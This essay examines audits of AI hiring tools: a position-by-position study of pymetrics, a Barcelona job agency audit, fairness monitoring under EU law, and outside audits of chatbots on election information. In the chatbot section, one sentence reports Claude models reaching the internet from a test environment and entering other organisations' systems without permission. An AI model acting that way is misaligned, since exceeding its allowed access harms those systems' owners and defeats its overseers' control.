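Most of New York's published audits give one set of ratios for a whole tool, so a reader cannot tell how the tool treated applicants for a particular job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines results by position for pymetrics, whose software passed an outside audit in 2020. The study covers 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The software satisfied the four-fifths rule for every racial group when all positions were combined, but it had an adverse impact on Black applicants at about one in ten of the positions with enough data.

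### The data and the terms of access

Each record contains the applicant's score, the date, the position and the employer. An anonymous ID shows when the same person applied somewhere else. The software scores applicants from 0 to 1 on how they played pymetrics' games, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the software recommended 58.2% of applicants. The researchers treated everyone else as rejected, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

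As in 2020, pymetrics could review a draft for confidential information 30 days before publication but could not change or veto the findings. Unlike the 2020 contract, the data agreement included no payment to the university. The company could cancel the agreement at 30 days' notice, and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data, so it kept some leverage while the work was under way.

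The agreement also barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Their access ended on 31 December 2025, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results, although they can do so for Gerchick and colleagues' collection of New York audits. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, presumably could recalculate them, but it did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment.

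The research plan attached to the agreement is mostly about whether the same people get rejected everywhere. It mentions comparisons between groups only in general terms, so it did not commit the researchers to testing each position separately. The choice to test by position is easy to defend because the US guidelines also assess adverse impact job by job.

### How pooling can hide a disparity

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result, also from pooled data.

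Bommasani and colleagues call this kind of analysis improper, or at least incomplete, for a vendor that serves many employers. They point out that a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal overall rates.

The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. Suppose 200 White and 200 Black people apply for each of two jobs:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
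|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 112 of 200 (56%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 280 of 400 (70%) | 272 of 400 (68%) | 0.97 |

The pooled ratio is close to 1, but the tool fails the four-fifths rule for White applicants in job A and for Black applicants in job B. Neither gap is plausibly due to chance ($z$ = 4.4 for job A and 5.1 for job B). Black applicants for job B do not benefit when other Black applicants are selected at a higher rate than White applicants for job A.

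Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in no single job. Suppose the acceptance rate is 80% for one job and 30% for another, regardless of race. If 300 of 400 White applicants choose the first job and 300 of 400 Black applicants choose the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 67.5% for White applicants and 42.5% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.63. An auditor who saw only the pooled figures would attribute this disparity to the tool, when it came from where people applied. New York's rule allows this kind of pooling, and the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

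### The results for individual positions

The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Pooled rate divided by White rate | Average of the position ratios | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
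|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 0.839 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 0.91 | 0.870 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 0.916 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 1.00 | 0.962 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is the share of the 772 positions compared, not of all 1,746. The 82 positions make up only 4.7% of all 1,746, but the study can't show how the software treated Black applicants at the 974 positions left out of this comparison.

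The study also labels 0.839 the "aggregate" impact ratio for Black applicants, although dividing 52.5% by 58.3% gives 0.90. The figures can both be right because they are calculated differently. According to a note to one of the study's tables, the aggregate ratios are averages across positions, whereas the 0.90 comes from merging all the applications first. The ratio for White applicants confirms this. They had the highest pooled rate, so their pooled ratio would be exactly 1, but the table gives 0.962 because some other group did better at many positions. Similarly, in the example of the two invented jobs, the Black applicants' ratio is 1 in job A and 0.70 in job B, which averages 0.85, although the pooled ratio is 0.97. Chance also lowers the averages somewhat, since one group will usually come out ahead at each position even if the software is fair.

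About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions, though this figure does not measure how many people the software wrongly rejected. If the software had recommended Black applicants at those positions as often as it recommended the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded, or about 7% of all applications by Black people. The shortfall for Asian applicants was larger (29,320 applications) but made up a smaller share of their applications (about 4%), because many more Asian people applied.

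Dividing the shortfall by the 39,986 applications that Black people sent to the 82 positions gives an average gap of 29 percentage points. These positions were large, averaging 488 Black applicants each. If the comparison group was equally large, a gap of more than about 6 points would rarely arise by chance. But large positions were more likely to make the list, because significance depends on sample size. The 25.9% is therefore poor evidence that the most popular jobs had the most biased models.

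The 82 positions may not represent 82 separate faults either. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so one bad model could account for several of the 82.

The software had an adverse impact on Black applicants at 8 of 48 positions in computing and mathematics but only 2 of 64 in sales. Merging positions into broad occupations still hid nearly all the disparities. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.646 for Black applicants (eight positions) and 0.790 for Asian applicants (ten positions).

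The researchers found few gaps between men and women. They also tested combinations of sex and race, which pymetrics had not done when it was audited in 2020. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with an adverse impact on them, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants overall, but the benchmarks differ. Black women were compared with the most successful combination of sex and race, which is a higher bar than the most successful race, the benchmark for Black applicants overall. Bommasani and colleagues describe the disparities as similar for men and women of the same race.

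### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Before the researchers corrected for the number of tests, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Some of these were probably false alarms. Even if the tool were fair, a test at the usual 5% level would show a given group significantly behind a fixed comparison group about 2.5% of the time, or in about 19 of the 772 positions.

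The risk of a chance finding was higher here because the researchers compared each group with the best-performing one. With four equally large groups, a given group would fall significantly behind the best performer by chance about 6% of the time, or at 48 positions. Requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of these chance findings, mainly at positions with many applicants.

The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. For each test, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the tool treats both groups alike. The auditor then ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

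$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The $k$ results with the smallest p-values count as significant. With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and 0.0065 for the hundredth smallest. The standard loosens as more results have small p-values.

After the correction, 82 positions still showed evidence of adverse impact on Black applicants. For Hispanic applicants, the number fell from 46 to 6, so most of the apparent evidence was too weak to rely on.

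If the correction worked perfectly, on average at most about four of the 82 positions would be false alarms. The real number could be somewhat higher, because the correction assumes that the auditor chose the comparison group before seeing the results, and because it covers the full list of significant gaps, from which the researchers kept only those with a ratio below 0.8. But with gaps averaging 29 points, chance cannot explain most of the finding.

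The 54 positions that dropped out may still have had real disparities. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter as much legally, since an agency could investigate a single employer. An applicant who sues over one job does not need to correct for tests of 771 others, unless someone picked that job because its figures looked bad.

### How the results fit with the 2020 audit

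The 2020 audit and the later study can both be right, because the auditors checked the tests that pymetrics ran on a balanced set of past players, while the later study measured results for real applicants. The researchers could only conjecture why models built to pass the test failed it in use, because they could not see how pymetrics developed the models.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the past players differed from each employer's applicants. The overall results contain a hint of this. In one place the study describes the scores as percentiles, which would mean that about half of pymetrics' reference players scored above 0.5, whereas the software recommended 58% of real applicants. But elsewhere the study calls the score a probability, in which case the 58% would not be evidence of such a difference.

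Some bad models could have passed the original test by chance, but their true ratios would probably be only slightly below 0.8. At a position where the most successful group has a rate of 60%, a gap of 29 points means a ratio of about 0.5, so a lucky result on the balanced set does not explain the typical affected application.

Thresholds are a less convincing explanation. pymetrics tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles, and the study's cut-off of 0.5 appears to match the lower one. But some employers divided recommended applicants into further tiers, or used five tiers. If recruiters looked only at the top tier, the resulting disparities may have been larger or smaller than those in the study.

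The software also changed over the period covered by the records, which begin well before the audit and end more than two years after it. Some applicants played 16 games, but the auditors had examined a version with 12. The study does not give results by year, so it cannot show whether the problem was worse before or after the audit. It also does not report whether pymetrics withdrew the models at the 82 positions, as the company had said it would.

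An auditor could narrow down the causes by running the models from the 82 positions on the data that pymetrics used to approve them. If the models passed, the likely cause would be the difference between the players in that data and the real applicants. If they failed, someone probably skipped or changed the test. This should be possible for many of the models, since pymetrics reran 495 of them for another part of the study.

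### Repeated rejection by different employers

An audit of one employer cannot show whether the people it rejects also get rejected elsewhere. Suppose two employers each reject 40 of the same 100 applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, both will reject about 16 of the same people, but if they use the same model, both will reject the same 40. Each employer's selection rates and impact ratios could be identical in the two cases.

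The researchers call it systemic rejection when the software recommends someone for none of the positions they apply for. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, it would have happened to $0.418^4$, or about 3%. In a more careful comparison that used each position's own rejection rate, the researchers found more systemic rejection than expected by chance at every number of applications.

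About 84% of people applied just once, and only 522 applied to exactly ten positions. Of those 522, 4% failed everywhere, which is about 21 people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed everywhere, a much larger group of roughly 3,600.

In some cases the repetition was automatic because different companies shared 42 of the models. A person who applied to two companies using the same model would get the same score from both. More often the models differed but used the same game results, because pymetrics kept an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a poor internet connection might unknowingly carry those results to several employers.

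To test whether applicants who kept applying would eventually be recommended, the researchers asked pymetrics to score a random sample of people with every model it could still run. They obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone was recommended by at least 52 of the models.

Applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers also simulated a more plausible search. For each person, they drew positions at random from those that shared at least one applicant with a position the person had actually applied for. People needed to apply to 25 positions before the chance of failing at every one fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. The figure of 25 is only a rough estimate, because 0.1% of 939 people is about one person.

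#### Is a shared vendor to blame?

The study's comparison with independent decisions shows that the outcomes were related, but not that using one vendor was harmful. If ten employers each assessed applicants accurately for similar jobs, a weak applicant might well fail at all ten. The researchers had no separate measure of applicants' ability, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude from the repeated rejections.

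Bommasani and colleagues tried to address the problem by analysing Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment with fictitious job applications, where the rate of repeated rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess of repeated rejections in their own data may therefore be specific to centralised screening by algorithm.

This inference is weak. Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, so the applications had few of the lasting differences in quality that, among real applicants, could lead several employers to reject the same person. The experiment also seldom sent the same résumé to several positions, so the researchers had to treat résumés with matching names and certain other characteristics as one applicant. A better comparison would follow real people who applied to employers with different vendors.

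Philosophers also disagree about whether repeated rejection is a good objection to shared algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that, even when firms share a ranking, a person rejected by one may still be hired by another if each firm hires the best candidate still available and the stronger candidates have taken other jobs. That reply works less well for pymetrics, whose models compared each score with a fixed cut-off. A person who scored below the cut-off would still fail after everyone with a higher score had found work.

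The same paper accepts that shared algorithms would be especially worrying if they made members of one race or sex more likely to fail everywhere. The pymetrics study does not break down its repeated rejections by race, so this remains an open question. Fortune quotes Creel, one of the study's authors, as saying that when one vendor dominates a sector, its shortcomings can spread across the sector.

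### What the records leave out

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues could not count affected people who had not stated their race or positions where too few applicants had. They expect their counts to be too low as a result. This is probably right for the numbers of people and positions, but the true rates were not necessarily worse than the reported ones, since applicants who did not state their race may have had different scores.

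People whose race is unknown seem to have been recommended more often than everyone else. The software recommended 58.2% overall, but no racial group's rate was above 58.3% and most were well below it. If the 58.2% is an average over applications, the rate must have been around 60% for people whose race is unknown and about 55% for everyone else. This could be because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race. If the employers that said no also had models that recommended more people, we could infer little from the difference about the people who declined to answer.

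About 35% of applicants whose country is known lived in the United States, and the most common city in the data was London. The racial categories and the four-fifths rule are American, but the researchers do not give separate results for US applicants. This matters most for the findings about Asian people. Residents of India could make up nearly two-fifths of that group, and a gap between Indian and White applicants for a job in Mumbai might have different causes from one in Chicago.

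The study also measures only the software's recommendations, and a hiring manager might have interviewed people the software did not recommend. The researchers cite other work in which recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of candidates ranked in the bottom half, though those recruiters had fewer applications to read. For positions with thousands of applicants, it is reasonable to assume that few people with a bad score advanced. But the US guidelines apply first to the result of the whole hiring process, and the study cannot show whether later stages reduced or increased the disparities.

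The researchers also did not test whether the games predict performance at work, which the 2020 auditors had left out too. Without that evidence, nobody can say how many of the rejected applicants would have done the job well, and it is hard to compare the study with experiments that change only the name on an application. Bommasani and colleagues mention that Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. That figure is for employers treating equivalent applications differently, whereas the 10.6% is for software that gave different results to people who had played the games differently, and some of those differences might be relevant to the job.

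Finally, all the data comes from one vendor with an unusual product. In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note that companies are now building hiring tools from language models and agents, which may behave differently. The researchers could not get comparable records from other vendors, and they worry that their findings will make companies less willing to share data. They want legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right to access such data, as the EU has done for the largest online platforms.

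### The dispute over disparate impact in US law

The study uses a criterion that the federal government has been trying to abandon since 2025. On 23 April that year, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). According to *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical analysis by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the order seeks to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order told agencies to make these cases a low priority and pushed them to drop pending ones.

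The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026, which declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, would also make cases harder to win. Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection test has an adverse impact needs evidence that the test is valid. The Office of Legal Counsel says instead that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", and that only those with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. An employer using pymetrics could then probably defend the games without showing that they predict performance.

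Former leaders of the EEOC and other agencies dispute this. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, and they criticise the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Their objection has some force, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

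The EEOC has nevertheless changed course. Its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 gives priority to intentional discrimination, according to the law firm AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop collecting the annual EEO-1 reports, in which larger employers give the demographic make-up of their workforce. Bommasani and colleagues had named these reports as an existing source of federal data. Losing them would make it harder to notice an employer with an unusual workforce, but because they cover only employees, they could never show which applicants a screening tool rejected.

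Private lawsuits continue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a judge has let job applicants aged 40 or over pursue a collective claim that Workday's AI tools discriminated against them, and in July 2026 she refused to let the company immediately appeal the disparate impact issue, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The applicants are suing under the federal age discrimination law, which the Justice Department's opinion expressly does not address.

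The federal dispute affects how an auditor judges the results more than what the auditor measures. Selection rates for each position are still useful to private claimants, to states with their own laws and to employers that want to know what they bought. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. But an auditor can no longer assume that a ratio below 0.8 will interest a federal agency.

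Under the opinion, even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. The opinion does not discuss hiring software, but its reasoning might apply to pymetrics' practice of searching for a model that satisfied the four-fifths rule. A vendor that stopped this practice to satisfy the Justice Department could leave its customers more exposed to disparate-impact claims from applicants.

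## Following candidates through a public job agency in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* follows candidates further through hiring than the pymetrics records, which end at the software's recommendation and omit what recruiters did next. Its author, Gemma Galdón-Clavell, heads the auditing firm Eticas.ai and co-wrote the critique of New York's exemption for small groups. She examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, covering September 2017 to September 2022. The agency finds candidates for employers by searching TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

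### Seven stages from vacancy to employer

Software does the work at only two of the seven stages, and the agency's records have gaps at every stage.

| Stage | Who or what acts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Employer | A documented check for discriminatory requirements |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | Agency staff | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
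| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Analyst | The terms |
| 4. TalentClue runs the search | Software | The filters used, and how the platform matches and ranks people |
| 5. TalentClue returns profiles | Software | The candidates it left out |
| 6. The analyst picks a shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for choosing or rejecting anyone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on outcomes |

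TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. According to Barcelona Activa's 2023 web page *Access to job offers*, the agency does not handle vacancies with age or gender criteria, except for subsidised hiring of particular groups. That may well be true, but an auditor cannot check it because nobody recorded which filters the analysts used.

Auditing the whole process matters because small disadvantages multiply across stages. If women pass each of four stages at 93% of men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is $0.93^4$, or about 0.75, which fails it. An auditor who examined only one stage would miss the disparity.

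### Similar hiring rates, different shortlisting rates

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of the people hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's. The difference was not statistically significant. A gap of 1.7 percentage points would normally be significant with more than about 3,300 hires, so the records probably contain fewer. The records may also be unrepresentative, since the agency did not systematically collect outcomes from employers.

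Larger gaps appeared in shortlisting:

| Records compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

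The mid-salary gap is highly significant (p < 0.001), but Galdón-Clavell gives no confidence interval for the ratio. If the band contained 50,000 records for each sex, the 95% interval would be about 0.75 to 0.82. The data are therefore good evidence that women did worse, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. The 0.8 threshold matters less here than in New York, because neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold.

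The salary results also seem to leave out many records. Men's shortlisting rate was below 10% in all three salary bands but 11.89% overall. This would make sense if some records had no salary band and analysts shortlisted candidates in those records at a higher rate.

The result for women aged 46 to 55 is weaker. It has no p-value, and the published rates give a ratio of 0.78 rather than 0.77. Candidates of that age had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group, so the low ratio partly reflects the high rate among men. The gap also doesn't grow steadily with age, since the ratios for the younger groups were 0.94, 0.87 and 0.93.

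Galdón-Clavell made roughly 60 comparisons and doesn't describe any correction for making so many, so about three could be significant by chance. The results with p < 0.001 are unlikely to be due to chance, even though repeated records from the same people make the evidence look stronger than it is. The mid-salary gap would be significant even with only 5,000 independent records for each sex.

She argues that an audit limited to the model's output, like the one New York requires, would have looked at the overall hiring figures and found no discrimination. This is doubtful, because TalentClue's output is a list of profiles, and the hiring figures also reflect choices by analysts and employers. A plain comparison of shortlisting rates would have shown a gap, since women were shortlisted at a lower rate than men in every age group. But pooled figures would not have shown where the gap was largest.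 In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates and 14.6% of those shortlisted, so they were shortlisted at less than half the rate of men.

### Non-binary candidates and people over 55

Candidates who registered as non-binary or "other" had a shortlisting rate of 3.51%, compared with 11.89% for men, a ratio of 0.295. Ten of their 285 records led to a shortlist, and about 34 would have at the men's rate. If the records were independent, the ratio would probably lie between 0.16 and 0.53, so chance would be a poor explanation for the gap. But the records could come from a few dozen people, and one or two candidates with unusual profiles could then affect the result considerably. Galdón-Clavell calls the finding indicative.

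The agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers. This adds little evidence of a difference in treatment, because the agency forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate 285 records would include no referrals about 23% of the time.

The data contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. A proportionate share would be about 77,500 records. In her abstract, Galdón-Clavell describes the absence as "age-related exclusion", but in the results she accepts that someone may have truncated the ages or removed the records when cleaning the data.

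A data artefact seems the most likely explanation for the absence of older candidates. Biased searches and employers' preferences could greatly reduce their number, but would rarely reduce it to zero over five years, especially among people who had merely registered. Barcelona Activa's 2019 plan gave priority to long-term unemployed people over 45, and it would be odd if none of them were over 55. In similar services elsewhere in the province, 20% of participants in 2019 were 55 or older, according to the provincial government's infographic *Recull d'activitats per als serveis locals d'ocupació* (Diputació de Barcelona). An auditor could settle the question by checking birth dates in the agency's original registration records.

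Other figures in the audit conflict. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender, which would leave about 378,000 with a gender recorded, but she also reports more than 240,000 records each for men and women, or more than 480,000 in total. She counts 242 candidates from outside the EU and says the agency forwarded 0.077% of them, but one person out of 242 is 0.41%. Perhaps the figures come from different versions of the dataset. These conflicts are a reason to distrust the results for small groups, but they do not undermine the finding of large gaps between men and women.

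### How the gender gap changed over five years

In 2017, men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's. By 2022 the gap had narrowed to 1.3 points. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy.

A gap measured in percentage points tends to shrink when selection rates fall. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the figures imply selection rates of about 21.3% for men and 14.8% for women in 2017, a ratio of 0.69, and 9.7% and 8.4% in 2022, a ratio of 0.87. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69 as the overall rate fell, the gap would still have shrunk to about 3.3 points. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from the lower overall rate, and the rest from the increase in women's selection rate relative to men's.

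An auditor who visited only in 2017 would have found a ratio well below four-fifths, and one who visited only in 2022 would have found a ratio above it, but neither could have told whether the gap was growing or shrinking. Galdón-Clavell found no record that the vendor had retrained its model or that the agency had tried to fix the gap, so an employer that waits for a known software update before testing again could miss a change like this. Some of the change may be seasonal, because the data cover only the last four months of 2017 and the first nine months of 2022.

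Candidates today may face quite different odds from those in the audit. Galdón-Clavell published her results in 2026, nearly four years after the last record in the five-year series. In the meantime, Barcelona City Council (2025) announced a new employment website with an AI assistant that offers people jobs to match their skills and interests. The agency also now has written rules for vacancies, Barcelona Activa's *Protocol per a la gestió d'ofertes*, under which it either accepts an employer's vacancy or gives reasons for refusing it.

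### Why the disparities cannot be attributed to the software

TalentClue did not show the agency or the auditors how it matches and ranks candidates, or whether it had tested the platform for bias. If few women appeared in the results for an engineering job, the agency's data would not show whether the cause was the ranking, the analyst's keywords, a filter for sex, or a shortage of women with the right skills.

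The missing record of excluded candidates is a more basic obstacle, because it can even reverse the apparent direction of a disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the database are equally suitable for a set of vacancies:

| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Profiles the search returns | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Candidates the analyst shortlists | 40 | 24 | |
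| Shortlisted, as a share of profiles returned | 10% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Shortlisted, as a share of suitable candidates | 4% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

Suitable women are 40% less likely than suitable men to reach the shortlist, and the search causes the whole disadvantage. An auditor who has only the returned profiles would wrongly conclude that women had an advantage.

The data also lack candidates' skills, experience and detailed qualifications, but they include education level, which shows how much such information could matter. Candidates with higher education were shortlisted at rates 40% to 42% below those of high school graduates, possibly because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women were a majority in several of the more educated groups. In a hypothetical example, analysts shortlist 15% of less educated candidates and 9% of the others, regardless of sex. If 60% of women and 45% of men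 have higher education, analysts shortlist 11.4% of women and 12.3% of men, a ratio of 0.93. Education could therefore explain some of the gap between men and women, but probably not a ratio as low as 0.786.

Galdón-Clavell denies that candidates' preferences explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts match people to vacancies. But Barcelona Activa's web page describes some vacancies that candidates apply for themselves, and if someone turns down an offer, the agency removes them from the selection for that job. The page is from after the period she studied, so these arrangements may not have applied then. If they did, preferences could have affected the figures.

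### Missing records as a finding

An auditor could have found most of these gaps without calculating anything, by asking the agency for its search terms, its filters and its reasons for rejecting people. The gaps would be a problem even if every ratio were 1, because a rejected candidate who asked why could not get a reliable answer, and a manager could not find an analyst's mistakes to correct them.

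Outcome testing also depends on these records. For each search, the agency would need to save the vacancy, the search terms and filters, the platform version, and the profiles returned, in order. It would also need to save the analyst's choices, the employer's decision, and enough information to reconstruct who was in the database at the time. An auditor could then rerun a saved search, changing only the candidates' sex, to test the platform separately from the analyst. If saving every search is too expensive, a random sample would do.

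Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined employers' recruitment processes but, as its *Key findings* acknowledges, not their outcomes. More than 30 employers volunteered evidence for the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026. The regulator concluded that many of them probably let software make decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement. Only a few of the employers regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias.

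The ICO also read the risk assessments that data protection law requires for much of this processing. According to ICO's *DPIAs*, most contained only limited descriptions of how a bought-in tool worked, which suggests that British employers have the same difficulty with vendors as Barcelona Activa. One employer used a chatbot to interview candidates and decide who reached the next stage. It answered "unsure" when the form asked whether this was automated decision-making, then rated the remaining risk as "very high" and did nothing to reduce it. The assessment is clear evidence of a badly run process, but it does not show whether the chatbot favoured anyone. In Barcelona, by contrast, the auditor found disparities but could not trace their causes.

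### Monitoring between audits

Galdón-Clavell recommends that organisations monitor fairness continuously as well as having independent audits. She has a commercial interest in this, because her venture-backed company makes software that automates such monitoring, according to Mozilla's *An Expanding Ecosystem*. The Barcelona audit was part of FINDHR, an EU-funded research project, and CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation* lists Eticas as a partner. However, Gerchick and Akselrod of the American Civil Liberties Union, who do not sell monitoring software, also want audits to be ongoing and to reflect how employers use the tools in practice. The changes in Barcelona's gender gap also support continuous monitoring.

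The EU's AI Act will require providers of hiring systems to monitor them after launch, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, propose a way around this, developed partly by staff of the Spanish job platform InfoJobs. After applying for a job, a candidate can state their ethnicity, for example, on a web page run by an independent organisation. The organisation turns the answer into a number $G$, picks a random number $R$, and splits the answer into two shares:

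$$G^{(1)} = G + R, \qquad G^{(2)} = -R$$

If the answer is 3 and the random number is 58, the platform receives 61 and the independent organisation keeps −58, then deletes the original answer and the random number. Neither can learn anything about the candidate from its share alone, but a joint calculation on protected data can combine the shares and output only totals for each group. People who decline to answer get a dummy number, so the platform cannot tell who took part. The method protects candidates only if the two organisations don't secretly combine their shares, and the results could mislead if some groups answer less often than others.

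InfoJobs staff ran a demonstration covering 1,778,532 applications to 8,429 job offers from the first half of 2024. It took about 46 minutes, so computing time would not prevent monthly checks. False alarms are a greater concern. An employer that tests a fair tool every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Someone should therefore review the records after an alert before concluding that the tool is unfair.

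Small groups are harder to monitor. The offers in the demonstration averaged 211 applications each, so a group that makes up 5% of applicants would have about ten people per job. With a selection rate of 50%, the margin of error would be roughly 31 percentage points either way. Combining jobs makes the estimate more precise but, as in New York's pooled audits, can hide problems at individual employers. He and colleagues therefore recommend publishing two averages, one that weights each employer or department by its number of applicants and one that weights them all equally.

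## Outside audits of general-purpose AI systems

A hiring tool scores or selects candidates, so its auditor knows roughly what to count. But people ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT about tax, homework, illness and much else. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by, for example, editing files or using websites, can also do things nobody asked for. Before auditing a chatbot or an agent, someone has to decide which uses to test and what counts as a failure.

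### Why criteria are harder to fix

New York could set one test for hiring tools because they all score or classify applicants. No similar test covers everything a chatbot does. Even for a single type of question, the auditor has to decide how to treat refusals and omissions. If the auditor counted only false statements, a chatbot that refused to discuss elections would get a perfect score on election questions.

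There is also no agreed population of inputs to sample. An auditor can sample the applications that one employer received last year, but usually only the company that runs a chatbot can see what its users ask, so outsiders write their own questions. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published in The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them, about one per county. Loving County in Texas, with fewer than 100 residents, therefore counted about as much as Los Angeles County, with nearly ten million. Sampling by county is a sensible way to find places that chatbots serve badly, but it gives a poor estimate of how many voters get a bad guide.

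An AI product may change during an audit. States United's *AI and Elections* describes 497 answers from Google's AI and ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and another 402 in early 2026. The form of Google's answers changed during this period, apparently more for elections than for other topics. When the researchers asked Google's AI why, its answer mentioned accuracy and making money, but a chatbot's account of its own updates is weak evidence. The researchers also tested Google's AI through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing, because two people who type the same question may get different answers.

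A list of harms drawn up in advance can leave out one that later occurs. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor who only graded Claude's answers for accuracy and offensive language would have missed this behaviour.

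### Seven chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Voting rules are one of the easier subjects to audit, because questions such as when registration closes have official answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) paid the consultancy Dewey Square Group to test ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features.

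The testers asked AI platforms common voter questions, in English and Spanish, about 63 closely contested races for the House, the Senate and state governorships. Gardner (2026) reported for IFPG, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, that they had analysed 151,872 answers by late October. The sample covers the places where a misled voter might most affect the result, but it does not represent the whole country.

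In the October data, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR. The testers judged that 5.9% of answers, fewer than half of the faulty ones, contained mistakes serious enough that a voter who relied on them might register too late, turn up on the wrong day or leave out something the state requires. In one of the worse cases, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

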